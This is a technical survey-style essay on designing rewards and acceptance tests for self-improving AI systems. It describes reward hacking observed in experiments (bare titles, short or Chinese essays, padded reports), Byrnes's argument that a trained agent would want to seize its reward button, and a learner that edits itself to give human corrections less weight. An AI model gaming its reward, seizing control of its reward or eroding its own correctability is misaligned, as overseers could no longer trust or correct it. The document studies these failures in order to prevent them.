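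One reader replied that developers will have to solve the problem anyway, because gaming the reward ruins useful work as well as safety. For example, an AI researcher whose reward depends on impressive papers will write papers that impress people but don't work. Byrnes answered that developers can get useful work without solving the problem. They can tell a system to earn a billion dollars and press a reward button only once the money is in the bank. This works until the system can seize the button. It also fails for work that people can't check by waiting. He puts alignment research in that category because experts there have long been persuaded by arguments that contradict each other.

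The same reader replied that it would be a very hopeful sign if a system could seize the button but went a year without doing so, and Byrnes agreed. In Byrnes's own scenario, the system could not reach the button, and nobody knew how to stop it from wanting to seize it.

Another reader pointed out that people don't simply chase reward. A mathematician, for example, would probably refuse a drug that only gave the feeling of having solved a famous problem. Byrnes accepts this. His explanation, which is similar to Turner's, is that agents come to want the things that have tended to come just before reward. An agent trained with a button may therefore have no interest in tampering with the wire behind it, but want someone to press the button, and so it would still want control of the button.

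Byrnes is persuasive about the outer objective but less so when he claims that every reward in the set is dangerous. That claim assumes an agent that can outplan the people around it, and he accepts that ordinary correction will keep working for some time before agents reach that level. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a policy moving objects around a simulated kitchen cannot affect the test that scores its reward formula, but some systems can affect theirs even if they cannot outplan people. A fitness assistant talks every day to the person whose satisfaction is its test, so it can change what satisfies them even though its instruction to satisfy them never changes.

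### Criteria that change during a single training run

Running a full outer loop on a large language model would require training it many times. Many developers instead have a second model revise the reward criteria during a single training run. This takes much less compute, but it usually removes the step that tests a new reward by evaluating the policy it produces.

*Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind called Meta Policy Optimization. A small model writes essays and a larger one grades them using a written prompt. Every ten batches, a third model reads a sample of the essays, their grades and the current prompt, looks for gaps or loopholes, and rewrites the prompt. Over 40 revisions, the grading criteria became longer and more detailed, and most of the meaningful changes came in the first five to ten.

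The comparison with fixed prompts shows the reason for adapting the prompt. When the larger of two graders used a fixed prompt from domain experts, the policy learned to submit only a title, and the grader still often gave it 4 or 5 out of 5. Two reruns failed in the same way. GPT-4o compared essays from the finished models in pairs, which gave these ratings on a scale like the one used for chess players.

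| Grading prompt | Smaller grader | Larger grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes during training | 1168 | 1244 |
| Fixed, written by experts | 1084 | 706 |
| Fixed, the simple prompt from which the changing one started | 984 | 1111 |
| No training | 794 | 889 |

The changing prompt also did better than one that researchers had refined by hand over more than 60 training runs. The policy still hacked the reward at times, writing bare titles, very short answers or essays in Chinese, but the third model detected and closed each loophole. Most of the benefit seems to come from catching hacks early in the run.

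Nothing measures whether a revised prompt is better during training. The third model decides, and neither it nor its instructions change. A rising reward doesn't show that the prompts are improving, because the revisions kept raising the number of points available, and later prompts gave the same essays a smaller share of those points than earlier prompts did. The only outside check came after training, and its results conflicted. On summaries of legislation, the model trained with the changing prompt came closest to human-written summaries, but GPT-4o preferred the output of a model trained with a fixed prompt that GPT-4o had helped write. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favoured its own standards.

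Shao and colleagues keep a changing criterion for their research assistant if it gives different scores to the latest reports. This tests whether the criterion is informative, but an informative criterion can still reward the wrong thing. For example, if half the reports open with a confident summary, a criterion that rewards confident summaries will separate them very well, even if those reports are no better.

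*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that changing the criteria is not enough, because the arithmetic that turns verdicts into a score can also fail. Suppose the research assistant starts inventing statistics. The company adds a criterion against this, with a weight of 1, to the three positive criteria, whose weights total 6. A report that invents its figures but meets every other criterion still scores 6/7, or 0.86. A rule that cuts the whole score when a report invents figures would stop this much faster.

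Their method therefore treats the whole scoring system as a small program and lets an AI designer edit any part of it, including how it combines scores. Every five training steps, the designer studies recent outputs and their scores, decides what has gone wrong and drafts several repairs. The procedure then applies each repair to those outputs and adopts the best one if it improves on the current system. The model that marks the outputs stays fixed.

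Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on writing and role-play and had three other models judge the results. They also reran Shao and colleagues' method for comparison. A separate audit counted known forms of reward hacking, and the designer never saw its categories.

| Method | Writing quality | Writing outputs with hacking | Role-play quality | Role-play outputs with hacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
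| No training | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| Fixed criteria | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| Shao and colleagues' evolving criteria | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| Whole scoring system evolves | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

In this test, evolving criteria did no better than fixed ones on quality, and on role-play they came with more hacking. This is weak evidence against Shao and colleagues' method, because they designed it for tasks with web searching, while a rival team ran it on a small model and on tasks without any searching. A more useful result is that quality fell to 56.3 on writing and 60.6 on role-play when a model was trained from the start on the designer's final scoring system. That system apparently suited the policy at the end of the run much better than the one at the beginning. This supports the case for letting rewards change, because it suggests that no amount of care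 in advance would have produced an equally good fixed reward.

Other methods let less of the reward change. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a fixed reward model continues to define quality, and a language model can only add penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) retrains the reward model alongside the policy, but keeps it tied to the final outcome by using only examples whose scores agree with that outcome. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, by contrast, uses no human labels or stronger model. It rewards a criteria-writing model when its criteria lead a frozen judge to rank pairs of answers correctly. The frozen judge makes this loop more stable, but the pairs come entirely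 from the policy's own output, so the loop receives no outside information about quality.

### Evaluators that have to earn their place

A fixed evaluator can also become less useful as agents improve. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses coding agents that, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrite their own programs. In a post about the work, Iacob and colleagues report that long searches under a fixed evaluator stalled because, once the agents were strong enough, the evaluator could barely distinguish between them.

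The evaluator can change only at checkpoints. Between checkpoints, a frozen evaluator grades every agent while the search generates candidate replacements. At each checkpoint, the current evaluator and the candidates all grade a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected. The most accurate one is used until the next checkpoint, with ties going to the current evaluator. The agents can edit almost everything, including the evaluators' code, but not the examples or the scoring machinery.

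The comparison is deliberately cautious, so that a lucky start isn't enough for a challenger to win. An evaluator with $S$ right verdicts and $F$ wrong ones is scored at the 5th percentile of a $\text{Beta}(1+S, 1+F)$ distribution, roughly the accuracy it very probably exceeds. A challenger that is right on 9 of 10 examples scores about 0.64, which is below the score of about 0.80 for an incumbent that is right on 170 of 200.

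When a challenger replaces the old evaluator, the procedure deletes every score that depended on the old one. In a control experiment that kept the old scores, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking of agents. A developer who improves a flawed evaluator but keeps its past scores may therefore still be selecting for the traits the flawed evaluator rewarded.

On DeepSWE, a set of programming problems, the best agent from this search solved 82.1% of problems it had not seen, compared with 75.0% when the evaluator was fixed. Both searches had tests of the code, and the part that changed was an extra reviewer that commented on each solution. The fixed search found no better agent in the later part of its run, while the other search kept improving.

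Paper writing has no tests, so the evolving reviewer supplied the whole signal. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted an average of 40.5% of papers from the best writer, compared with 21.8% from the writer produced by a fixed-evaluator search. One of the four reviewers came from the same evolving search, but excluding it changes the averages only slightly, to 43.7% and 25.7%. It is more troubling that one reviewer accepted 5% of the best writer's papers and another accepted 86%. The papers clearly became more acceptable to AI reviewers, but it is much less clear that they became better. In proof writing, where human grades anchored the grader, the gains were smaller. The best prover had the highest average mark, 4.33 out of 7, but a hand-built system with an average of 4.07 produced more complete proofs.

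Iacob and colleagues also applied the idea to reward design, the task that *Eureka* had given to a language model. Agents wrote reward functions for a four-legged robot learning to walk, and the researchers then tested the agents on writing rewards for jumping. The outer measure changed on a schedule, with an obstacle in the robot's path that grew over time. All five searches produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five when the walking task stayed the same. This suggests that a fixed outer objective can be too easy as well as wrong, though five searches is a small sample.

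### Finding the flaw at one remove

These designs differ most in what decides whether a change to the reward stays.

| Design | What may change | What stays fixed | What decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned reward formula | How the signals combine | The signals and the test tasks | The trained policy's success on those tasks |
| User-guided reward | The mix of measured signals | The aim of satisfying the user | Feedback that the system can influence |
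| Revised grading prompt | Criteria and point ranges | The revising model and its instructions | The revising model's opinion |
| Evolving research criteria | Criteria written during training | Criteria written before training | Whether a criterion separates the reports |
| Evolving scoring system | Criteria, scoring rules and how they combine | The marking model | A rerun on recent outputs |
| Replaceable evaluators | The agents and their evaluators | Examples with known answers | Accuracy on those examples |

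Only the first and last rows have an outer measure that is both independent of the system and able to reject a change. Even there, the outer loop optimizes whatever the measure rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. Suppose the research assistant's outer check looks only for the points in the experts' notes. Long reports that mention every possible view will contain more of those points. The proposer has no access to the check, but lists that reward breadth will produce assistants that pass it more often, so the proposer learns to write such lists and the assistant learns to pad its reports.

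No step in this chain looks like cheating. The assistant followed its criteria, and "covers all relevant views" is a sensible one. If the company had trained the assistant directly on the check, someone reading the reports would probably have suspected the check. Now they have to trace the padding to a criterion, and the criterion to a preference that the proposer learned from a score. Cheng and colleagues recommend that people inspect the rewards before using them, which is practical for a formula with four signals but would be much harder for a scoring program that a designer has been editing every five steps.

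The extra level offers some protection. Direct training would test the outer check on every report the assistant wrote, perhaps millions of times. An outer loop of 128 training runs has only 128 scores to learn from, so it may take longer to find subtle flaws in the check. But with so few scores, luck also matters more. If 128 lists were all equally good, with a true pass rate of 60% on 200 questions and independent errors, the top scorer would look about 9 percentage points better than it was. Fresh questions would expose that error but not the padding, because the same check would mark the answers.

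*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this weakness in ordinary training on human judgements. Developers train a reward model on human approval, then evaluate it by whether people approve of the resulting policy, so the reward model and the evaluation tend to fail in the same places. A two-level design has the same weakness whenever its levels share a source of judgement, such as a language model or a group of users.

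Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed examples also limit what their evaluators can learn to detect. They partly address this by adding a second reward. AI reviewers had been accepting AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones, and the fixed examples did not correct this bias. After each replacement, the researchers therefore collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them, while still marking those reviewers on the fixed examples. The search found a reviewer that was about equally strict with AI-written and human-written papers. This worked because people already knew about the bias and which papers it favored. For the padded reports, the company would first have to notice the padding, so someone would have to read the reports without using the experts' notes as a checklist. It could then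 correct the outer check, or impose a limit on length that no gain in the outer score could override.

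## Tests that a proposed change must pass

An outer loop that keeps the best of four new lists of criteria will keep one even if all four are worse than the list in use. An acceptance test prevents this by comparing each proposed change with leaving the system as it is. The strictest version requires a proof that the change is an improvement. Looser versions accept a forecast or a statistical result instead, and some allow a small loss by design.

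### Proof before change

The Gödel machine, the theoretical design behind the Darwin Gödel Machine's name, may rewrite any part of its program once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave it two parts to start with. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the environment and the utility function $u$. The searcher also writes possible replacements for the program. A replacement takes over at time $t_1$ only if the searcher has proved that

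$$u(\text{switch at } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at } t_1)$$

If the machine does not switch, it keeps searching, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite it might find later. The proof must also cover the later changes that the new program would make. This is why the machine can replace even its own proof searcher.

A Gödel machine can replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the change is useful by its current one. This is current-utility evaluation with a proof in place of a forecast, and it has the same weakness when the goal is wrong. One of Schmidhuber's example axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever a certain input reads "11". A machine that found a way to feed itself that input could prove that doing so was useful.

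Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a machine that makes only the rewrites it can prove useful must pass up some good ones. Schmidhuber doesn't see this as a problem, because people can't prove those rewrites useful either. Uncertainty doesn't rule out a proof in principle, since a proof can be about probabilities.

A developer who required proof that each change was an improvement would reject almost all of them, because nobody has suitable axioms for a modern AI system. It may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to switch, but no known axioms predict how a language model will react to a new tool. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, point out that giving a coding agent another tool may not help, because a testing tool designed for one setup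 may confuse the agent in another.

### Forecasting what an experience would teach

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method, MCVL, that tests a proposed change with a trial run instead of a proof. MCVL is for agents that store their experiences and train on samples of them. Each experience records a situation, an action, the reward and what happened next. A large reward from a faulty sensor can redirect the agent's training, so MCVL treats every new experience as a proposed change to the agent.

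The agent has a reward model, which predicts the reward for an action, and a value function, which predicts the total reward from then on. When a new experience arrives:

1. The agent compares the reward it received with the reward model's prediction. If they are close, it stores the experience without further checks.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of itself. One trains for a fixed number of steps on the stored experiences, and the other trains for the same number of steps on those experiences plus the new one.
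3. Each copy acts for $n$ steps from the same starting points. The agent scores both with its current reward model and value function, which it freezes during the comparison. The score adds up the predicted rewards $r_0, r_1, \dots, r_{n-1}$ for the $n$ steps and the value $q$ that the value function predicts for everything afterwards, all discounted for delay:

$$\text{score} = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{n-1} + \gamma^n q$$

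4. If the copy that trained on the new experience scores at least as high, the agent stores the experience. If not, it discards the experience and starts a new episode.

Ordinary training then resumes, and the reward model and value function go on learning from whatever the agent has stored.

In one test, an agent moves a box by stepping on arrows, and the designers want the box to go up. A faulty cell at the bottom gives a reward of 5 whenever the agent presses it. An ordinary agent learns to keep pressing it, which pushes the box down. The MCVL agent's reward model does not predict this reward, so the agent runs the check. The copy that trained on the experience seeks out the faulty cell, the frozen evaluator scores it lower than the other copy, and the agent discards the experience. In a variant where the agent can collect the 5 and still move the box up, it keeps all such experiences.

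The check has to cover enough future training steps for a change in behaviour to show. Opryshko and colleagues also tried comparing the policy before and after a single training step, but this did not reliably prevent hacking, because one step barely changes what the agent does. By the time its behaviour does change, the value function and the reward model have already learned to rate the new behaviour highly.

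The method has a simple guarantee. Suppose that, for both copies, the evaluator's score is within $\epsilon$ of the true value by the intended objective. The comparison between them can then be wrong by at most $2\epsilon$. The agent will therefore reject any experience that would lower the true value by more than $2\epsilon$, and will never reject one that would raise it by more than $2\epsilon$. If the trial runs reproduce the world exactly, then

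$$\epsilon \le \big(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}\big)\, e_r + \gamma^n e_q$$

Here $e_r$ is the reward model's largest error and $e_q$ is the value function's. With a discount factor of 0.9, ten steps, $e_r = 0.01$ and $e_q = 0.5$, the bound on $\epsilon$ is about 0.24, so the agent might accept a loss of up to 0.48.

The error bound $\epsilon$ must also hold for the copy that has learned to hack. This is difficult because that copy visits situations the evaluator has rarely or never seen, where the evaluator's errors are likely to be largest. But errors that affect both copies equally cancel out, so the real margin may be smaller than $2\epsilon$.

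Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, each with a fault planted in its reward function. One robot arm, for instance, received a reward of 50 if it stayed in a small region for 15 frames. Ordinary agents exploited the faults. In all seven tasks, MCVL did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, although training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

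Much of this success comes from the starting data. Before the test begins, the agent needs experiences that contain no hacking, so that its evaluator can learn what normal progress looks like. The researchers built copies of each gridworld without the fault, while for the robots random movement was enough, because it rarely triggered the fault. In the box-moving task, MCVL did no better than an ordinary agent without such data, but 300 training steps on clean data were enough in every run. When the researchers removed the check and froze the reward model after this early training, the agent still matched one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The check improved results where the early reward model contained errors.

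In one gridworld, a bucket made every tomato look watered, and MCVL avoided it only when the researchers supplied a simulation of the world that the bucket could not distort. MCVL also can't correct a mistake that the evaluator has already learned.

### Fifty harmful candidates

Many self-improving agents use a cruder test. They run the old and new versions on a set of tasks and keep whichever scores higher, so a change can pass by luck. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) reports experiments in which an average of 45.59% of the changes that passed such a test were equal to or worse than what they replaced.

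A conventional statistical test with a 5% error rate lets a harmful change through one time in twenty. That sounds safe until the system makes many attempts. If it proposes fifty harmful changes and the developers test each one independently, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, deal with this by setting an error budget for the whole run. Before attempt $k$, the procedure reserves an error rate $\alpha_k$ for it, and the reserved rates may never add up to more than a total $\delta$. One possible schedule is

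$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

With $\delta$ at 5%, the first attempt is allowed a 2.5% chance of error, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. These chances add up to no more than 5%, however many attempts are made. The chance that at least one of several errors happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most 5%. The attempts don't need to be independent, which matters because a self-improving system bases each proposal on the results of the last.

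One test that fits this scheme works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and, on each task, bets part of the stake that the new version will beat the old one. The developers accept the change if the stake reaches $1/\alpha_k$. If the new version is no better, the stake is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches this threshold is at most $\alpha_k$. The developers can therefore check the stake after every task and still keep the error rate within $\alpha_k$. At an error rate of 5% the stake has to reach 20, but at the tenth attempt on the schedule above it has to reach 2,200.

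This caution also causes good changes to fail. Wu and colleagues simulated a moderately useful change and allowed up to 512 observations. It passed 28.7% of the time at an error rate of 5%, but only 4.6% of the time at the stricter rate used for a tenth attempt. Small improvements need a lot of evidence. With a simple test that Wu and colleagues analyse, about 7,200 fresh questions are enough to give a change that improves the pass rate by 5 points an 80% chance of acceptance at the 5% level. For a half-point improvement, the figure is about 720,000. More sensitive tests need fewer questions, but the company with expert notes on 200 questions would still struggle to detect a half-point improvement, because it amounts to a single question.

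Wu and colleagues tested the error budget on 2,000 sequences of 40 proposals each, in which a program adjusted the settings of a numerical method. When the program adopted whatever looked better on eight quick trials, 76.5% of the sequences included at least one change that was not an improvement. With the budget, none did, and the final success rate was slightly higher (77.7% instead of 75.8%), but the program needed about nine times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test with no budget also made no errors and needed fewer evaluations than the budget did. In a second set of simulations, the budget reduced the share of sequences with errors from between 3% and 4% to about 0.2%. However, nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, and final performance was lower in all four settings. The budget therefore prevented little harm in these experiments. It would make more sense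 where a single bad change could do serious or permanent damage.

Gao and colleagues use a looser standard. They limit the expected share of harmful changes among those accepted, and count a change as harmful only if it lowers performance by at least a set amount. Each accepted change adds to the allowance for further errors, so later tests don't have to become so strict. A language model decides how much of the allowance to use on each candidate. Its influence over the test is limited because it must decide before the test begins and cannot use more than remains, so bad choices should only waste the allowance. Across three benchmarks and two models, the share of accepted changes that were not improvements fell from 45.59% to 2.78%, and final scores were higher than under the stricter statistical tests.

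These tests work only if the system cannot tamper with them. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data and the record of the budget in a protected layer that no candidate may alter, and even a restart must not reset the count of attempts. Test questions also become less reliable with reuse, because a system that designs each change after seeing how the last one did on the same questions will gradually fit itself to them. Wu and colleagues therefore draw new test samples after finalizing each candidate. Gao and colleagues reuse questions and correct for it, which works only if the correction is large enough.

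Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% evaluated the result on tasks that had not been used to choose the changes, and 22% reran the whole process at least twice and checked the results. They also mention a robotics study in which one change after another passed its test, but the robot never completed the task.

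### Small losses that add up

A test that tolerates a small loss may be harmless for one change and ruinous for a series. Suppose each new version of the research assistant may score up to half a point below its predecessor. After fifty changes, the total loss can be

$$50 \times 0.5 = 25 \text{ points}$$

even though every change passed. If the company instead compares every version with a frozen copy of the original, the total loss can never exceed half a point, apart from measurement error. Gao and colleagues' guarantee has this gap, because their tolerated loss is relative to the previous version. So does MCVL's, since each accepted experience may cost up to $2\epsilon$.

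Comparing only with the frozen copy doesn't protect later improvements. If the assistant improves from 60 to 80, a rule that only forbids scores below 59.5 would let it fall back by 20.5 points. A company could require both comparisons, one with the original and one with the best version so far, each with a tolerance of half a point. This takes little extra work if the company has kept the old versions and can still run them.

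As Wu and colleagues note, Feng, Emerson and Simon had already studied this problem in medicine in 2021, under the name "bio-creep". They looked at prediction models whose makers win approval for successive updates by showing each time that the new version is not much worse than an approved one.

Requiring a definite gain each time reverses the arithmetic. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, analyse agents that rewrite the prompts, tools and code around a fixed language model, usually in response to tasks they have failed. The danger is that a repair for those tasks breaks something that used to work. Cai and colleagues therefore use two checks. The change must add at least $\lambda$ to the overall score through the failed tasks, and on the tasks that used to succeed, the average change must be no larger than $\delta$. If the agent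 fails a share $Z$ of its tasks, then

$$\text{overall gain} \ge \lambda - (1-Z)\,\delta$$

An agent that fails 30% of its tasks and fixes a third of those failures gains 10 points. If its results on the other 70% shift by at most 5 points on average, it loses at most 3.5 points there, for a net gain of at least 6.5. When the procedure also allows for measurement error at every step, the guaranteed gains add up over the whole run.

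The same caution prevents the rule from certifying improvements to an agent that already scores near the top of the scale. The rule has to assume that every permitted shift on the successful tasks is a loss, and no possible repair to such an agent is large enough to outweigh that. If an agent fails 10% of its tasks, $\delta$ is 5 points and the measurement errors total 2 points, the rule cannot certify any improvement once the agent's score reaches 93.5%. Measuring each candidate's actual loss, instead of assuming the worst, raises this limit but requires more evaluation.

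### A limit on what the system can become

All these tests assess one candidate at a time. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider every model that a system could eventually turn itself into. They measure the flexibility of this family of models by its VC dimension, a standard measure equal to the largest number of examples that the family can sort into two classes in every possible way. Polynomials of degree $d$, for example, can do this for $d+1$ points on a line. A polynomial of degree 19 can therefore fit 20 examples perfectly even if coin tosses decided their classes, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it has learned anything.

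Now suppose a system may raise the degree whenever this improves its fit. Each step looks like progress, and nothing tells the system to stop. Wang and colleagues call this the utility-learning tension. Let $\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}$ be the set of all models that the system's own rule for accepting changes could lead it to. They prove that the system is certain to learn from enough data, whatever the source of the data, if and only if

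$$\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}) \le K \quad\text{for some finite } K$$

The theorem's guarantee has to hold for every possible source of data, and learning can still succeed without it. Large neural networks often have far more capacity than this theory would allow for the data they train on, yet still do well on new examples. Any system on a finite computer also has a finite $K$, though it may be so large that the guarantee would need more data than anyone has. The size of $K$ relative to the amount of data is what matters in practice.

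Wang and colleagues turn this into a test with two parts. Before looking at the validation data, the developers fix a family of models whose VC dimension is at most $K$, and they reject any change that leads outside it. The change must also reduce the error on $n$ validation examples by more than $2\varepsilon_V + \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest improvement worth having and, apart from a constant factor,

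$$\varepsilon_V \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta_V)}{n}}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta_V$, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least $\tau$. If $K$ is 100 and $\delta_V$ is 5%, 10,000 examples give an $\varepsilon_V$ of about 0.1, and only improvements of more than 20 percentage points can pass. A million examples lower that threshold to about 2 points. But the developers can reuse the same examples for any number of changes without raising the probability of failure above $\delta_V$, because the bound covers the whole family at once.

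A system that gains from more capacity also gains from weakening the rule that limits its capacity. Wang and colleagues therefore require that the test stay fixed or that any change to it preserve the limit. They don't claim to have solved the problem of how to enforce this requirement.

The same researchers later argued, in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), that a system can pass every test of its behaviour and still become harder to correct. Their simplest example is a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections, and edits itself to give the corrections less and less weight. It still does its job well, so a performance test would accept each edit. They suggest also testing how much a system still responds to a batch of corrections. For the research assistant, the company could correct a few misleading citations after each change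 and check whether the assistant becomes more careful with others.

### Why failures persist

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) showed that rejecting a change can be unsafe when conditions shift, even though it leaves a working system in place. In the study, language models repeatedly edited small programs that control what users may do, usually to make the programs use fewer resources.

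The first version of one program checked the user's permission before every action. An edited version saved money by storing the result and checking again only when the user's access token changed, and it passed every test. The researchers then introduced delegated permission, which let someone further up the chain of delegation withdraw a user's access without changing the token. The edited version kept acting for users who no longer had permission, while the original still worked correctly.

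The researchers gave the system new tests that exposed the fault, but its archive still held the old scores, which ranked the unsafe program highest. In 22 of 48 runs, the system that relied on old scores kept choosing the same unsafe program through the last of 100 edits, even though its archive contained a correct one. When the researchers updated the scores, the system chose a program that passed its tests in all 48 runs, though a few of these programs were still unsafe on separately written tests. Iacob and colleagues had also found that a new evaluator made little difference if the system kept the old evaluator's scores.

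The researchers also compared applying current tests to the program that the system edited next, to the program that it ran, and to both. Testing only the program to be edited gave the next edit a safe starting point but did not protect users, because the number of unsafe programs in use stayed at 22 of 72. Testing the program in use reduced that number to zero on the original tests.

Failures can also persist when every score is up to date. If the current program and all its proposed repairs fail the test, the usual rule is to reject the repairs and keep running the current program, even though it is known to be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues started from 42 failed programs and asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for repairs. In 14 cases, no repair passed. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while restoring the original program made all 14 safe.

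The original program isn't always safe either, because new conditions may break it too. Based on these experiments, a system should run only a program that passes the current tests, fall back on an older one if that passes, and stop if none does. In the main experiment, systems that followed such rules ended with fully correct programs and still cut running costs by more than 43%, not counting the cost of the tests. Stopping is harder for a service that people depend on, so its developers would need to keep a simple, reliable version ready.

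### Changes declared in advance in law

Two bodies of law already allow AI systems to change within limits that their makers have declared in advance. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review a significant change before selling the changed device. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, lets the maker submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Under FDA guidance, the plan for a device that uses AI should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application, but any other significant change still needs one.

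The statute also freezes the baseline for comparisons between devices. Many devices reach the market because their makers show that they are equivalent to an existing device. Makers must use the version of the existing device that the FDA reviewed, rather than a version since changed under a plan. This makes it harder for small losses to build up from one device to the next.

Article 43 of the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system that is substantially modified to undergo a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

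The two rules differ in who approves the limits. In the United States the FDA does, while the company makes the changes and usually runs the tests. Under the AI Act, the providers of most high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no outside body has to approve the changes they specify. Both rules suit changes that someone can describe beforehand, such as retraining a model on scans from a new type of scanner. A plan for the research assistant could allow it to reweight its criteria on style within a stated range. Writing a plan for an assistant that invents new criteria would be much harder.

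## Keeping the core objective fixed while the rest changes

Developers who limit what a system may change also have to decide how to combine the fixed and changing parts of its reward function. Suppose the research assistant's core objective is that every citation supports the claim beside it, and the assistant may revise its other criteria, which cover coverage and style. The company can easily lock the text of the citation criterion, but it is harder to deal with revised criteria under which reports with wrong citations score highly.

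### Three ways to combine the parts

Let $A$ be a report's adaptive reward, and let $V$ be 1 if the report violates the core and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest rule is a weighted sum, which charges a fixed penalty for each violation:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[A - 10\,V]$$

While $A$ lies between 0 and 1, a violation loses 10 points and gains at most 1, so it always lowers the reward. But the assistant might add criteria until $A$ ranges from 0 to 20, much as the revised grading prompts in Kim and colleagues' experiment made more and more points available. A report that violates the core and earns 20 then still scores 10 after the penalty, more than an honest report that earns 8, even though nobody has changed the core or its penalty.

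The penalty protects the core only if it is larger than the whole range of $A$. Dividing $A$ by 20 restores this protection, because a violation can then gain at most 1 again. Capping $A$ at 1 would also work, but every report above the cap would get the same score, and the assistant would stop learning from the adaptive part. Either way, the assistant must not be able to change the code that limits the range.

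A constraint sets a limit $d$ on how often the policy may violate the core, and maximises the adaptive reward within it:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[A] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[V] \le d$$

A strict ranking, or lexicographic rule, first finds the policies with the fewest violations and uses the adaptive reward only to choose among them:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{core}}} \mathbb{E}_\pi[A], \qquad \Pi_{\text{core}} = \arg\min_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[V]$$

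Suppose training could produce any of three policies.

| Policy | Reports that violate the core | Average adaptive reward | Weighted sum | Weighted sum with $A$ divided by 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 0% | 8 | 8.0 | 0.40 |
| Mostly careful | 1% | 9 | 8.9 | 0.35 |
| Careless | 100% | 20 | 10.0 | −9.00 |

The plain sum selects the careless policy. A constraint that allows violations in 2% of reports selects the mostly careful policy. A strict ranking selects the careful policy, and so does the sum if fixed code first rescales the adaptive reward.

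Training programs usually enforce a constraint by penalizing violations. The penalty rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. If the adaptive reward grows twentyfold, the penalty can grow with it, which is the main advantage over a fixed penalty. But the limit applies to an average, so a 2% limit allows 200 violations in 10,000 reports. The assistant will tend to commit them where they increase the reward most, which may be on the hardest questions, where readers most need the citations.

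A strict ranking of objectives has the opposite fault. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains that it lets an infinitesimal gain in the first priority outweigh a large gain in the second. If even the most careful writing gets one citation wrong in 10,000 reports, a ranking that puts accurate citations first will place an assistant that submits blank pages above one that writes reports. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their training algorithms converge to the policy that is best under a given ranking, so the problem lies in the ranking itself.

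The usual fix is to set a threshold above which all core scores count as equal. This is close to a constraint, and it makes training difficult. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the Bellman equation, which most reinforcement learning uses to calculate the value of a state from the states that follow it, does not apply to such problems. Some earlier methods never reached the goal.

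Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, tried a compromise that needs no threshold. They transform each score before adding, so that losses count for more than gains:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(1+x) & x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & x \le 0 \end{cases}$$

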